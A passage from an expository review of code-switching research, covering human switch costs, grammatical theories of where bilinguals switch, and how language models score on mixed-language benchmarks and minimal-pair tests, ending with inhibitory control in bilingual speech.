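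Parents also rarely switch languages at random. Someone who points at a dog and says "Look at the dog! *¿Te gusta el perro?*" ("Do you like the dog?") gives the child both words for the same animal. *Parental Language Mixing in Montreal* suggests that switching in response to what a child knows or is interested in could improve the input, although it might also make speech harder for young infants to follow. Huang and colleagues' program replaced words regardless of what the model had already learned, so its harmful effect on Chinese is no reason for parents to avoid mixing.

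## Understanding sentences that switch language

A child or a model can learn from mixed input, but a reader still has to process each change of language. In "la box" ("the box"), for example, the Spanish article *la* can lead a reader to expect a feminine Spanish noun, but the next word is English. Psychologists call any extra time, errors or difficulty after such a change a switch cost.

### Readers slow down, but less at familiar switches

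In *Linking frequency to bilingual switch costs during real-time sentence comprehension*, Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues had Spanish-English bilinguals in the United States read sentences that switched between the two languages at their own pace. The readers spent longer on parts that contained a switch than on equivalent parts in a single language. They slowed less for the kinds of switch that are more common in collections of bilingual speech and writing. Switches at a noun, as in "el soap", are more common there than switches inside a verb phrase, as in "mis amigos han cooked" ("my friends have cooked").

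Salig and colleagues conclude that bilinguals learn to expect switches where they usually occur. Frequency alone cannot prove this, because speakers may also prefer the switches that are easiest to process. In *Disentangling grammar and experience*, Treadway, Higdon and Valdés Kroff (2025) therefore used switches whose frequency varies by region. They tracked the eye movements of 39 advanced learners of Spanish on the east coast of the United States, where switching is common, and found that even these learners were sensitive to how such switches are distributed.

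The cost also depends on the direction of the switch, as Litcofsky and Van Hell found with Spanish-English bilinguals in *Switching direction affects switching costs* (2017). Which direction has the larger cost is less clear. In 2015 Bultena and colleagues found that, compared with staying in the opening language, switching into English slowed Dutch-English bilinguals' reading and switching into Dutch did not. But this compares English words with Dutch ones, which native Dutch speakers probably read faster anyway. When Bultena and colleagues instead compared words in the same language after Dutch and English openings, the cost was larger for switching into Dutch. That comparison is also imperfect, because the openings are in different languages.

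### Natural switches and habitual switchers

Many laboratory tasks use isolated words, so listeners lack most of the cues that would normally prepare them for a switch. *Linking Context to Language Switching* (2025) found that switching consistently impaired performance in one such task, and that background noise affected the size of the impairment. In *Bilingual Language Switching in the Laboratory versus in the Wild*, Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen (2017) used magnetic recordings of brain activity in 19 Arabic-English bilinguals to compare this kind of task with real conversation.

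In their laboratory task, participants heard single words and judged whether each matched a picture. Before each word, they saw either a colour that stood for a language or a photograph of a speaker. When the language changed from one word to the next, activity increased in frontal areas associated with effortful control. This happened even when the photograph showed a bilingual speaker, who might use either language.

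The same participants listened to five one-minute extracts from a three-hour conversation between two bilingual women. The researchers compared 70 switches in these extracts with 70 similar points where the language stayed the same. Natural switches increased activity in brain areas that process sound, but produced no detectable increase in the frontal areas. In the left hemisphere, the response was smaller when a switch began a new sentence than when it affected a single word. Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen suggest that the response may reflect surprisal, because switches may be more likely at larger boundaries.

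The researchers report no delay for speaking, but they did not analyse response times in the listening tasks, so the study does not show that people understand natural switches without delay. The conversation also differed from the laboratory task in several ways, including connected speech and no picture to judge, so it is unclear which of these differences changed the result.

Bilinguals seem to combine words from different languages into a meaning much as they combine words from one language. In an interview with Yuhas, *How Brains Seamlessly Switch between Languages*, Sarah Frances Phillips described an experiment in which twenty Korean-English bilinguals saw pairs of words. Some pairs made sense together, such as "icicles" and "melt", and others did not, such as "jump" and "melt". A brain area involved in combining words responded more strongly to the meaningful pairs, including when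 one word was Korean and the other English.

The effect of habit is clearest in a community where mixing is the normal way of speaking. Adamou and Shen (2019), in *There are no language switching costs when codeswitching is frequent*, tested Roma in Xanthi, northern Greece. About 15% of the words in their everyday Romani are Turkish, including verbs that keep their Turkish endings. The researchers recorded 16 two-sentence stories in four versions, two of which mixed the languages in ways the community does not. In one experiment, 37 people chose the picture that matched the story. In the other, 49 people pressed a button when they heard a particular word, which came right after the Turkish verb.

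| Version of the story | Choosing a picture (ms) | Recognising a word (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish only | 5,178 | 5,196 |
| The community's usual mixture | 5,756 | 5,360 |
| Unfamiliar switching between Romani and Turkish | 5,914 | 6,377 |
| Turkish verbs with Romani endings | 6,410 | 6,356 |

The paper's title overstates these results. People chose pictures significantly faster for the Turkish version than for their usual mixture, but this difference disappeared in stories whose verbs the community normally takes from Turkish. In the word task, the two familiar versions did not differ significantly, and people took about a second longer with the unfamiliar ones.

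That second may not all be processing time. The word came in the second sentence, and the times apparently run from the start of the recording, so they depend partly on when the word occurred. In Adamou and Shen's example, one of the unfamiliar versions has an extra pronoun before the verb. Still, the results fit Salig and colleagues' finding that a switch is easier to process when listeners have reason to expect it.

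### Better memory for switched details

A delay at a switch could also be a sign of closer attention. In *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information* (2025), Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues played short stories and conversations to 177 Spanish-English bilinguals, who then retold them. Each story or conversation had 14 key details. In the mixed versions, seven were in sentences that switched from English to Spanish and seven in sentences entirely in English.

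Listeners had an estimated 55% chance of recalling a detail from a switched sentence, compared with 45% for other details in the same recordings. Neither the choice of details nor a preference for Spanish explains the gap. People remembered both sets of details equally well when they heard the whole recording in one language, and they recalled more from recordings entirely in English than from those entirely in Spanish. But the benefit was limited to details in the switched sentences, and people did not remember the mixed recordings better overall.

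Listeners may have learned from experience that speakers switch to emphasise something. If so, the benefit should shrink when the switches seem arbitrary, and it should be larger for people who switch often. The researchers told about half the participants that the speakers had switched whenever a red circle appeared on a screen, but this made no significant difference. Switching experience also had no significant effect on the benefit in the planned analysis. The two correlated at 0.46 in a later exploratory analysis, but this is weak evidence because the analysis used recall estimates from a statistical model that already included switching experience as a predictor.

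### Early results for language models

Researchers usually test models on mixed text by counting correct answers, and in 2023 the results were poor. In *Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers*, Zhang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) gave large multilingual models four tasks, including translating Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, into English. The best openly available model they tested without further training had 13 billion parameters and scored 19.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. A 1.2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 31.9 after training on about 8,000 examples of the task. ChatGPT scored 27.6, close to the small trained models.

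Zhang and colleagues also had models summarise the same conversations in Hinglish and in English, and the models consistently did better with English. This comparison keeps the content constant, but it can't show whether the mixing or the Hindi caused the difference.

Newer benchmarks test models on reading, reasoning and factual questions in mixed-language text, without first training them on examples. The larger models typically score a few percentage points lower than they do in English. These tests are too different from the 2023 ones to show exactly how much models have improved.

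### English nouns in Arabic and Arabic nouns in English

*Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and ALLaM families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It adapted three existing tests: reading comprehension, general knowledge, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each question existed in English and in Arabic, German, French or Chinese.

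The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mix the languages in two steps. The model first replaced nouns in a sentence with gaps, then filled each gap with a suitable word from the translation. The original sentence supplied the grammatical frame, so its language is the matrix language. GPT-4o compared samples and ranked this method above one that matched words between the translations automatically. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

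| Model and other language | Other language only | Other language with English nouns | English with the other language's nouns | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 35 | 48 | 47 | 57 |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 61 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| Llama 70B, Chinese | 64 | 66 | 67 | 70 |
| Llama 70B, German | 67 | 67 | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen 72B, French | 68 | 68 | 65 | 69 |

Foreign nouns in English text lowered the scores of all eight models, while English nouns in other languages often raised them. Mohamed and colleagues interpret this as a structural imbalance, in which foreign words disrupt English sentences but English words help with others. For Arabic, a simpler explanation is that the models know English better, so a mix of the two should be easier than Arabic and harder than English. Llama 70B scored 66% on the mixed text both when English nouns were put into Arabic sentences and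 when Arabic nouns were put into English ones.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced about a fifth of the words at random, ignoring grammar. They expected lower scores than when they replaced nouns, but the results were similar, and Llama 70B did slightly better. The Roma listeners, by contrast, were much slower with unfamiliar kinds of mixing. However, the two model experiments may have replaced different numbers of words, so comparing them does not reliably show whether natural placement helps.

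Performance also depended on the instructions. Stating in the prompt that the English was mixed with Chinese raised Qwen 72B's score from 65% to 72%, above its score in English without that notice, but lowered Llama 70B's from 67% to 50%. Some of the points lost on mixed sentences therefore do not reflect a fixed limit on what a model can understand. Training Llama 8B to produce mixed sentences recovered 3 to 4 points.

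### Sixteen mixed varieties

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, January 2026) presents a benchmark that mixes English with twelve other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu appear both in their own scripts and in Latin letters, which makes 16 varieties. Its questions are about hard-to-remember facts. GPT-5.2 wrote four mixed versions of each question: one with words switched at random, one meant to sound natural, one that kept English grammar, and one that kept the other language's grammar.

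The eleven models scored on average about 11% lower, in relative terms, than they did in English. GPT-4.1, the strongest of them, fell from 40.1 to 36.8 out of 100, and GPT-OSS 120B fell from 28.3 to 22.2. GPT-4.1 is well behind the models available at the end of 2026, so these scores don't show how well the best current systems would do.

The models did slightly better on the versions that people found less natural. Native speakers rated a sample of the questions for naturalness from 1 to 5, giving the versions with the other language's grammar an average of 3.9 and those with English grammar 3.0. The models averaged 14.9 with English grammar and 14.4 with the other language's grammar. In some languages, the versions with English grammar also switched much more often. For Korean, the language changed at 28% of word boundaries with English grammar and 13% with Korean grammar. If every switch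 added a fixed amount of difficulty, the versions with more switches should have been harder.

### Is the lower score a switch cost?

In experiments, people usually understand sentences that switch language but read them more slowly. Salig and colleagues excluded participants who answered fewer than 80% of the comprehension questions correctly. The main scores in both model benchmarks are instead based on whether answers are correct. A standard transformer has no direct equivalent of a pause, because it passes every token through the same layers whether or not the language has just changed. Surprisal would be a closer match to reading time than accuracy is, but a drop in accuracy could still be a switch cost if the change of language caused it.

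Testing for weaker knowledge of one language requires a score for each language alone. If the mixture should be no harder than the more difficult of the two languages, any further loss needs another explanation:

unexplained loss = lower single-language score − mixed score

For Llama 70B with Arabic nouns in English, this gives 61 − 66 = −5, so weaker Arabic could account for the whole drop from 70%. For Qwen 72B with French nouns, it gives 68 − 65 = 3, a loss of 3 points that weaker French does not explain. The benchmark by Winata and colleagues has only an English baseline, so it does not allow this calculation. Its questions also rely on remembered facts, which models often retrieve less reliably in languages other than English, even without switching.

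Another possible cause is the artificial text. In Toba Batak, native speakers rated the questions about 2.7 out of 5 or lower for keeping the original meaning. GPT-4.1 scored 33.6 on this variety and 38.4 on French, but the difference could come from faulty questions as well as from the model's knowledge of the language. Researchers could ask bilingual people to answer the same questions, and compare the artificial sentences with switched sentences that bilingual writers produce on the same content.

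Foreign words may also take more tokens, as Arabic words did in the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained. Existing evidence suggests that the extra tokens are unlikely to be the main cause. On the general knowledge test, Llama 70B scored 72% with a mixture of Arabic and Chinese nouns and 70% with French and German ones, although its tokenizer probably splits words in the Latin alphabet into fewer tokens. Winata and colleagues also found no clear difference between native scripts and Latin letters, but neither comparison held the number of tokens constant. A suitable control would replace the English noun with a rare English synonym that splits into as many tokens as the foreign noun.

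To isolate the effect of the switch, researchers could present a word that the model has been shown to handle correctly, after an opening in the same language or in the other one, as Bultena and colleagues did with people. They could then measure the surprisal of that word and the words after it. Two single-language baselines are not enough, because the unexplained loss depends on which language supplies the frame. Qwen 72B lost points with French nouns in English but none with English nouns in French. English words are common in text in many other languages, while French nouns are rarer in English text, so the model may have been trained on more examples of English nouns in French than the reverse. That would resemble the effect of habit in people, but Mohamed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

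### The same ambiguous sentence for people and models

A few researchers have begun to give people and models similar switched sentences. *Processing Effects of Code-Switching in Humans and LLMs*, a 2026 conference abstract by Sokolova, Moskvina and Mirio e Silva, used sentences such as "Bill arrested the friend of the neighbor that was drinking coffee", in which either the friend or the neighbour could have been drinking. In speech, a pause before "that" favours the friend, and a pause before "of" favours the neighbour. The researchers expected a change of language in those places to have the same effect.

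The human participants each spoke one of five language pairs and read each sentence one word at a time. They mostly chose the neighbour, but the position of the switch moved their answers slightly in the expected direction, without affecting their response times. GPT-4.1 showed the expected effect only when the sentence switched from Spanish to English. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also showed it for those sentences, but showed a strong opposite effect when the sentence switched from English to Spanish. DeepSeek's responses were also faulty more often for switched sentences (6.0%) than for sentences in one language (1.5%).

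These results are preliminary, and the abstract does not give the number of participants. The designs also differed, in that people read only switches from their first language into their second, in several language pairs, while the models were given switches in both directions between English and Spanish. The experiment is mainly about how a switch changes the interpretation of a sentence, and accuracy cannot measure this when both interpretations are possible.

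## Where in a sentence speakers and models switch

Bilingual speakers switch languages more often at some points in a sentence than at others, and readers slow down less at the kinds of switch that speakers often make. Two of the best-known explanations for where speakers switch are Shana Poplack's equivalence constraint and Carol Myers-Scotton's matrix language frame. The equivalence constraint requires the two grammars to agree around the switch. In the matrix language frame, one language supplies the grammar of the whole clause.

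### Switching where the word orders match

In *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, Poplack (1980) proposed that speakers tend to switch where the word order on both sides is grammatical in both languages. One New Yorker said "I told him that *pa' que la trajera ligero*" ("I told him that so he would bring it fast"). Both languages put the purpose clause last, so this switch breaks neither grammar. A switch between "told" and "him" would not fit the pattern, because in Spanish this pronoun comes before the verb (*le dije*, "I told him").

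The constraint also rules out "a car *nuevo*" ("a new car"), since English puts the adjective before the noun and Spanish usually puts it after. Poplack took this phrase from a longer sentence that another linguist had invented. All 26 Mexican-American judges rejected that sentence, but it also used a Spanish infinitive where Spanish requires a subjunctive, so the adjective's position may not be the only reason they rejected it. In contrast, 94% of the judges accepted "Tell Larry *que se calle la boca*" ("Tell Larry to shut his mouth").

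Poplack's evidence came from the speech of 20 Puerto Ricans in East Harlem, whose command of Spanish and English varied. Both the fluent and the less fluent speakers switched often and nearly always followed both grammars. But the less fluent speakers mostly switched between sentences, where they were unlikely to break a rule.

When two languages have similar word orders, the constraint rules out very few switches. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Dutch and English word orders are similar, artificial Dutch-English training text may not need rules about where to switch.

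Poplack's article already contained an exception, *las palabras* heavy-duty ("the heavy-duty words"), in which an English adjective follows a Spanish noun. Deuchar (2020), in *Code-Switching in Linguistics*, describes others that Nartey recorded in Ghana in 1982. Adãŋme word order is noun, adjective, determiner, the reverse of English, yet speakers put English adjectives between an Adãŋme noun and its determiner. They also attached an Adãŋme tense marker to the English verb "help". This breaks Poplack's second rule, the free morpheme constraint, which excludes forms such as "eat-*iendo*" ("eating") unless the speaker has adapted the word to the other language's pronunciation.

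A few exceptions can't refute a tendency, but an example from MacSwan (2021) is harder to account for. With a Spanish pronoun and a Nahuatl verb, *Él kikoas tlakemetl* ("He will buy clothes") is acceptable but *Tú tikoas tlakemetl* ("You will buy clothes") is not. Both sentences put the subject where both languages allow it, so word order cannot explain the difference. The disagreement continues. In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, Poplack (2013) acknowledges "recurrent and ongoing attacks" on the proposals, while the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Five surprising truths about language mixing* still presents the equivalence constraint as valid for all language pairs.

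### One language supplies the frame

In Myers-Scotton's account, one language in a mixed sentence, the matrix language, supplies the word order and grammatical elements such as verb agreement, while the other supplies words or phrases. In *wo* dance *kar rahe hain* ("they are dancing"), Hindi supplies everything but "dance", including *kar* ("do") and the auxiliary *hain* ("are"). An invented version, *wo* dance *kar rahe* are, should sound wrong because the word that agrees with the subject is English.

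The frame explains some sentences that the equivalence constraint does not. A Welsh speaker in Deuchar's data said *ges i* dream weird *neithiwr* ("I had a weird dream last night"). "Dream" and "weird" are both English, but they follow Welsh order because Welsh is the matrix language. The frame explains the Adãŋme speakers' English adjectives in the same way.

Myers-Scotton also allows a whole phrase from the other language to keep its own internal grammar, as "wide-angle lenses" does in another of Deuchar's Welsh sentences. This exception covers more of the data but makes the account harder to test, since an English phrase in a Welsh sentence may follow either language's word order. The account depends on identifying the matrix language, which isn't always easy. *Language Interaction in Emergent Grammars* (2018) calls it a "moving target" in bilingual children, whose grammars are still developing.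 The account also doesn't obviously explain the Nahuatl pair, since both sentences put a Spanish pronoun into a Nahuatl clause.

Even a correct grammatical theory would leave speakers some choice about where to switch. Deuchar (2025), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, emphasises that norms for switching differ between communities.

### Moving the switch by one word

A test of language models does not have to assume that either theory is right. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, started from mixed sentences that people had actually produced. For each one, a program made a copy in which it translated one word next to the switch, keeping the number of switches the same. One natural sentence and its copy are:

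- **Natural:** "And I said maybe *etwas leiser singen, sonst ruf ich die Polizei*"
- **Altered:** "And I said maybe a little *leiser singen* …"

Both mean "And I said maybe sing a little quieter, or I'll call the police". The German *etwas* has become "a little", which moves the switch slightly to the right. If a model has learned where German-English bilinguals switch, it should usually find the natural version more probable:

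accuracy = number of pairs where P(natural) > P(altered) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose the token surprisals add up to 60 bits for the natural sentence and 63 for the altered one. The natural sentence is then eight times (2³) as probable, so the pair counts as correct. It would count equally if the natural sentence's total were only a tenth of a bit lower than the altered one's. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

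Sterner and Teufel built as many as 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 11 language combinations. Nine combine English with another language and use sentences from tweets. The other two, Turkish-German and Chinese-English, use transcribed speech. For the human comparison, the researchers told bilingual students that one sentence in each pair came from another bilingual and that the other had been changed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which people or models preferred the natural sentence.

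| Languages | People | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 79.4 | 62.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| Danish-English | 83.1 | 66.7 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Spanish-English | 85.1 | 64.1 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| French-English | 75.1 | 63.0 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| Indonesian-English | 86.1 | 63.7 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Italian-English | 86.6 | 65.1 | 73.9 | 75.5 |
| Dutch-English | 81.1 | 64.1 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
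| Swedish-English | 82.1 | 64.6 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Turkish-English | 85.6 | 60.9 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| Turkish-German | 87.6 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Chinese-English | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 67.7 |

The largest Llama model scored highest of those tested on German-English, but still significantly below the human average. That average comes from five people, who scored between 76.1% and 84.6%, while every other human figure comes from one person. Since two German-English judges could differ by more than eight points, the other rows give only a rough idea of how far the models are behind people. The French-English row, for example, does not show that the model has caught up with French-English bilinguals in general.

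The natural sentence is also not always better. Three people judged each of 335 German-English pairs, and all three chose the natural sentence in 205 pairs and the altered one in 22. For example, they preferred "*Das macht mich* angry and I dunno why" to the original, which had *wütend* instead of "angry". The largest Llama model also favoured the altered sentence in most of those 22 pairs. Sterner and Teufel could not rule out that some of the tweets were in its training data, but a model that had memorised them should have preferred the originals. Though 22 pairs are few, this agreement is better evidence of human-like preferences than the overall score.

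Some of the pairs contain errors. When one of the researchers checked 100 German-English pairs, only 84 contained a real mixed sentence with a clear meaning, and about three quarters of those made a fair comparison. In one unfair pair, translating "a" turned "a *neuer*" ("a new") into *einen neuer*, which a model can reject simply because it is ungrammatical German. Sterner and Teufel also left out switches next to nouns, although Poplack notes that speakers switch single nouns more often than any other kind of word.

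Larger models were not consistently better on Chinese-English. The five Llama models scored between 65.7% and 71.1%, and the largest scored lower than two of the smaller ones. The sample of 201 pairs may have been too small to detect a modest gain. But neither the small sample nor the use of speech seems enough to explain the result, because Turkish-German had only 216 pairs, also from speech, and its score rose by almost 16 points from the smallest model to the largest. Sterner and Teufel suggest that the separate scripts may matter, because Chinese and English share no tokens.

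They also tested an old claim that speakers switch less easily at grammatical words, such as pronouns and auxiliaries, than at content words. In nine of the eleven language combinations, changing the language of a grammatical word altered the largest model's probabilities significantly more than changing the language of a content word. The matrix language frame would predict roughly this. But they measured the size of the change and not its direction, so the result does not show that the natural sentence had a larger probability advantage in those pairs.

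### Syntax without the words

In a companion study, *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) tested whether a very small network, with about 2,700 parameters, could learn to pick the natural sentence from grammatical information alone. For each sentence, the network received the grammatical structures of a fully German and a fully English translation. The input included each word's part of speech, its links to other words and which language the original had used at that point, but not the word itself.

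After training on 7,501 German-English pairs, it scored 79.4% on new ones, the same as the human average. The researchers then replaced parts of its input with random values:

| Information made random | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4 |
| Types of grammatical link | 79.1 |
| Parts of speech | 77.7 |
| Both of these | 73.5 |
| Language of each word | 56.8 |
| All three | 51.1 |

Without the correct language labels, the network should have done no better than guessing. The 6.8 points it scored above that level must come from traces of how the program built the pairs, but they are too few to explain the full score. An ordinary language model trained on the actual words of the same pairs scored at most 64.5%, which also makes an easy shortcut unlikely.

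The patterns partly carried over to other languages. With no further training, the network scored between 72% and 76% on the other eight language combinations taken from tweets. It did worse on transcribed speech, scoring 66.7% for Chinese-English and 62.8% for Turkish-German. The patterns may therefore partly reflect how people write on social media.

The network matched the human score but may not judge sentences as people do. Unlike the largest Llama model, it was no more certain about pairs on which people agreed. The network and the Llama model also tended to make different mistakes, and both were wrong on only 4.4% of the pairs. Knowledge of the words evidently helps with sentences that syntax alone does not settle, and syntax helps with sentences that knowledge of the words does not settle. The comparison between their scores favours the network because it was trained on thousands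 of pairs made in the same way as the test, while the Llama model had no training on the task.

In the study, the network only had to choose between two positions about one word apart in a sentence that was already mixed. It did not have to predict whether someone would switch at all, or which of several possible words would be in the other language, so the result is too narrow to show that syntax determines where people switch.

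### Choosing between two grammatical verbs

Hindi-English speakers can often use either a Hindi verb or an English verb followed by the Hindi *karna* ("to do"). Both are grammatical, but one may sound unnatural, as "eat *karna*" does. Speakers prefer the English verb for "kiss" and the Hindi verb for "tear", and use either language for "change".

Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*, had 14 native Hindi speakers rate 30 such verb pairs in short Hindi sentences. They clearly preferred the Hindi verb in 13 pairs and the English one in three. In 12 they had no clear preference, and in the other two their ratings were split. The researchers compared these judgements with the perplexities that seven models assigned to the sentences:

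ratio = perplexity of the Hindi version ÷ perplexity of the version with an English verb

A ratio below 1 means that the model favors the Hindi verb. Each verb had 15 ratios, from five sentences in three spellings, and the researchers took a majority vote. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over three categories: Hindi preferred, English preferred and either acceptable. The models scored between 0.20 and 0.33, and none did significantly better than random answers, which scored 0.27.

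The voting rule accounts for some of this failure. A verb counted as acceptable in either language only if the vote was eight to seven, so the models could hardly ever give that answer, although it was correct for 14 of the 30 verbs. But they also did poorly on the 16 verbs for which people had a clear preference:

| Model | Hindi-preferred verbs correct (of 13) | English-preferred verbs correct (of 3) |
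|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 |
| Sarvam-1 | 3 | 2 |

Always answering "Hindi" would have been right for 13 of the 16, more than any model got right. The models mostly favoured one language regardless of which verbs people mix. Sarvam-1, an Indian model trained on a large amount of Indian-language text, favoured English.

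Perplexity may add to these biases because it averages over tokens. The English versions contain an extra word, *kar*, which should be easy to predict after an English verb and so could make those versions look more natural than they are. Sterner and Teufel instead used the probability of the whole sentence, which tends to penalise longer versions.

Choudhary and colleagues then used some of the human ratings to train small classifiers on the models' ratios, without changing the models. The best classifier, using Sarvam-1, separated the strongly Hindi verbs from the rest with 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for random answers. This suggests that the model contains some relevant information that its raw preferences do not show. The 80% figure is optimistic, though, because they tried many combinations of ratios and reported the best one without checking it on separate data. With Llama 3.1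 8B, the classifier did no better than chance.

Kodali and colleagues (2024), in *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, found that the number of switches and other common measures of mixing had little relation to how acceptable people found Hindi-English sentences, so these measures can't replace human judgements.

The two sets of results are compatible. The altered tweets often disturb the grammar around the switch, and a large model can learn such grammatical patterns from many different sentences. The Hindi sentences test habits attached to particular verbs, on which people agree less. To learn these habits, a model needs enough mixed-language text containing each verb, written by people with similar habits.

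### Why people switch at a particular word

Grammar limits where a speaker can switch, but it does not explain why they switch at one permitted place and not another. One influence is how predictable the next word is. People switched more often when the next word was hard to predict, both in informal bilingual speech (Myslín and Levy, 2015) and in online posts by Chinese students in the United States (Calvillo et al., 2020).

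Many researchers have explained this by saying that switching is easier for the speaker. A student who writes 洗衣房在 basement ("The laundry room is in the basement") may have switched because "basement" came to mind more readily than the Chinese word. If English was easier at that point, the English word should be more predictable than its Chinese equivalent. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2026) tested this prediction in *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design*.

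They used 1,476 mixed sentences from Calvillo and colleagues' collection, with a fully Chinese and a fully English version of each, and another 6,171 mixed utterances from recorded speech. Since average surprisal differs between languages, they compared relative values:

relative surprisal = surprisal of the word at the switch ÷ average surprisal in that language

If the Chinese word has a surprisal of 12 bits and the Chinese average is 8, its relative surprisal is 1.5. For the ease explanation to hold, the English word should have a lower relative surprisal.

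Consistent with the earlier finding, the Chinese word that the English one had replaced was harder to predict than a word in a similar position in an unmixed sentence, though only by about 1 bit. But the English word was even less predictable, with higher relative surprisal than the Chinese word in both writing and speech. Its surprisal was about 11 bits above the English average in writing and 6.5 bits above it in speech.

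Bhattacharya and van Schijndel conclude that ease for the speaker cannot be the whole reason for switching. Students might have switched because they lacked a suitable Chinese word, so for the main analysis of the written sentences, the researchers removed terms such as "lease" and "PhD", which made up about a quarter of the data. In more than two thirds of a sample, Chinese speakers judged the Chinese word at least as precise as the English one.

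The evidence measures ease imperfectly. The models for the written sentences were trained on Wikipedia, so they do not show which words a particular student had recently heard. The English versions were machine translations that had to contain the original English word, even if another would have fitted better, while the Chinese translators had no such restriction. English also has very predictable words, such as "the", that Chinese lacks. These lower the average surprisal of English words, which can make a noun look more surprising by comparison. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a simple link between predictability and ease than against speaker-based explanations in general.

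Bhattacharya and van Schijndel suggest that a switch may also warn the audience that something difficult is coming. This would fit the finding that listeners remember details from switched sentences better. But listeners could benefit even if the speaker switched for another reason, and the researchers say they have not shown that speakers intend a switch as a warning.

### What a model can learn from the resulting text

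Three students might write the same sentence about the basement but switch to English for different reasons. One could not think of the Chinese word, another wanted to draw attention to the location, and the third has friends who always say "basement". A model that learns from their posts receives the same sequence of tokens each time. It can learn that an English noun is likely there without having any such reason itself. A high score on the altered tweets would be compatible with people switching for any of these reasons.

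Text contains some clues to why speakers switch, such as who is replying to whom. A model could learn from these to switch less when the reader knows only Chinese. Researchers could test this by changing only the description of the reader. If the model's preference did not change, it would have learned where switches occur without learning how they depend on the audience. Its training text also comes from many communities with different norms, so its preferences may be an average that matches none of them.

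Some newer tests do take the setting into account. *ChiEngMixBench* (2026) examines whether models choose between English and Chinese technical terms as Chinese specialists in AI and computer science do. Those specialists keep words like "API" and "logits" in English within a Chinese sentence. The mixed questions by Winata and colleagues concern grammar instead. The researchers say the equivalence constraint inspired the versions that kept one language's grammar, but keeping one grammar is closer to choosing a matrix language. Native speakers preferred the versions with a non-English matrix language, which suggests that the choice of matrix language matters, at least in artificial text.

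*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve models on writing stories that mix Chinese and English. The 807 prompts described the characters and their situation but left the models to decide where to switch. Judges scored the switches on whether the character had the language skills to make them, whether they fitted the conversation, and whether they added anything. For example, a character who speaks English cautiously might repeat someone's English phrase to challenge it. The models performed unevenly, and differed especially in how well they made the two languages part of the story. Switches that mattered more to the plot also received higher scores, but the same judges rated both importance and quality, so one rating could have influenced the other.

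The judges were two language models, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and GPT-5.6-Sol had also written the prompts. Fiction also differs from everyday speech, since an author may switch languages for effect where few bilinguals would. The models had also been asked to mix languages, which differs from switching unprompted.

None of these newer tests replaces the comparison of altered sentences. That method needs the probability a model assigns to a sentence the researchers supply, and Choudhary and colleagues left out commercial models because their interfaces did not provide it. The scores for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

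## Choosing and keeping the language of output

Bilingual speakers sometimes have to avoid switching, for example when the listener knows only one of their languages. This takes some control, since both languages can be active at once. When a Dutch-English bilingual sees a dog and wants to say *hond*, the English word "dog" may be active too. A similar problem arises in a language model, because its vocabulary contains tokens from all its languages and any of them could come next.

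### Inhibition in human speakers

In 1998 the psychologist David Green proposed that speakers keep to one language by inhibiting the other. In Green's inhibitory control model, each word has a tag for its language, and a mental routine for the current task, such as naming pictures in English, suppresses words with the wrong tag. This suppression is reactive, meaning it begins only once a word is active and is stronger for more active words. A native Dutch speaker therefore has to inhibit *hond* strongly to say "dog", but has to inhibit "dog" much less when speaking Dutch.

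If inhibition takes time to wear off, returning to the stronger language should be harder than switching to the weaker one. In 1999 Renata Meuter and Alan Allport tested this by asking bilinguals to name digits aloud in the language indicated by the background colour. Switching slowed the speakers more when they returned to their first language, even though they knew its number words better.

Later studies have not consistently found this asymmetry. In 2004 Albert Costa and Mikel Santesteban found that switching slowed highly proficient Spanish-Catalan bilinguals by similar amounts in both directions, even when they switched between their first language and a much weaker third one. A 2021 meta-analysis by Miriam Gade and colleagues found little evidence for the asymmetry overall. Where it does occur, it may be caused by lingering activation rather than inhibition. Speaking a weaker language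 may require extra activation, some of which could persist and interfere with the next word in the stronger language.

An experiment with three languages can separate these explanations. Suppose someone names digits in German, then English, then German again. If the speaker inhibits German when switching to English, the last response should be slower than in the order French, English, German, because the speaker inhibited German more recently. If activation of German lingers instead, the last response should be faster. Andrea Philipp and Iring Koch found in 2009 that it was slower, and this result is better evidence for inhibition than the disputed asymmetry.

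Switching is easier when speakers can choose the language. In 2018 Angela de Bruin and colleagues found that Basque-Spanish bilinguals who chose the language for each picture were still slower when they switched, but they named pictures faster overall than when they had to stay in one language. Daniel Kleinman and Tamar Gollan found in 2016 that switching didn't slow people down when they always named a given picture in whichever language came more easily.

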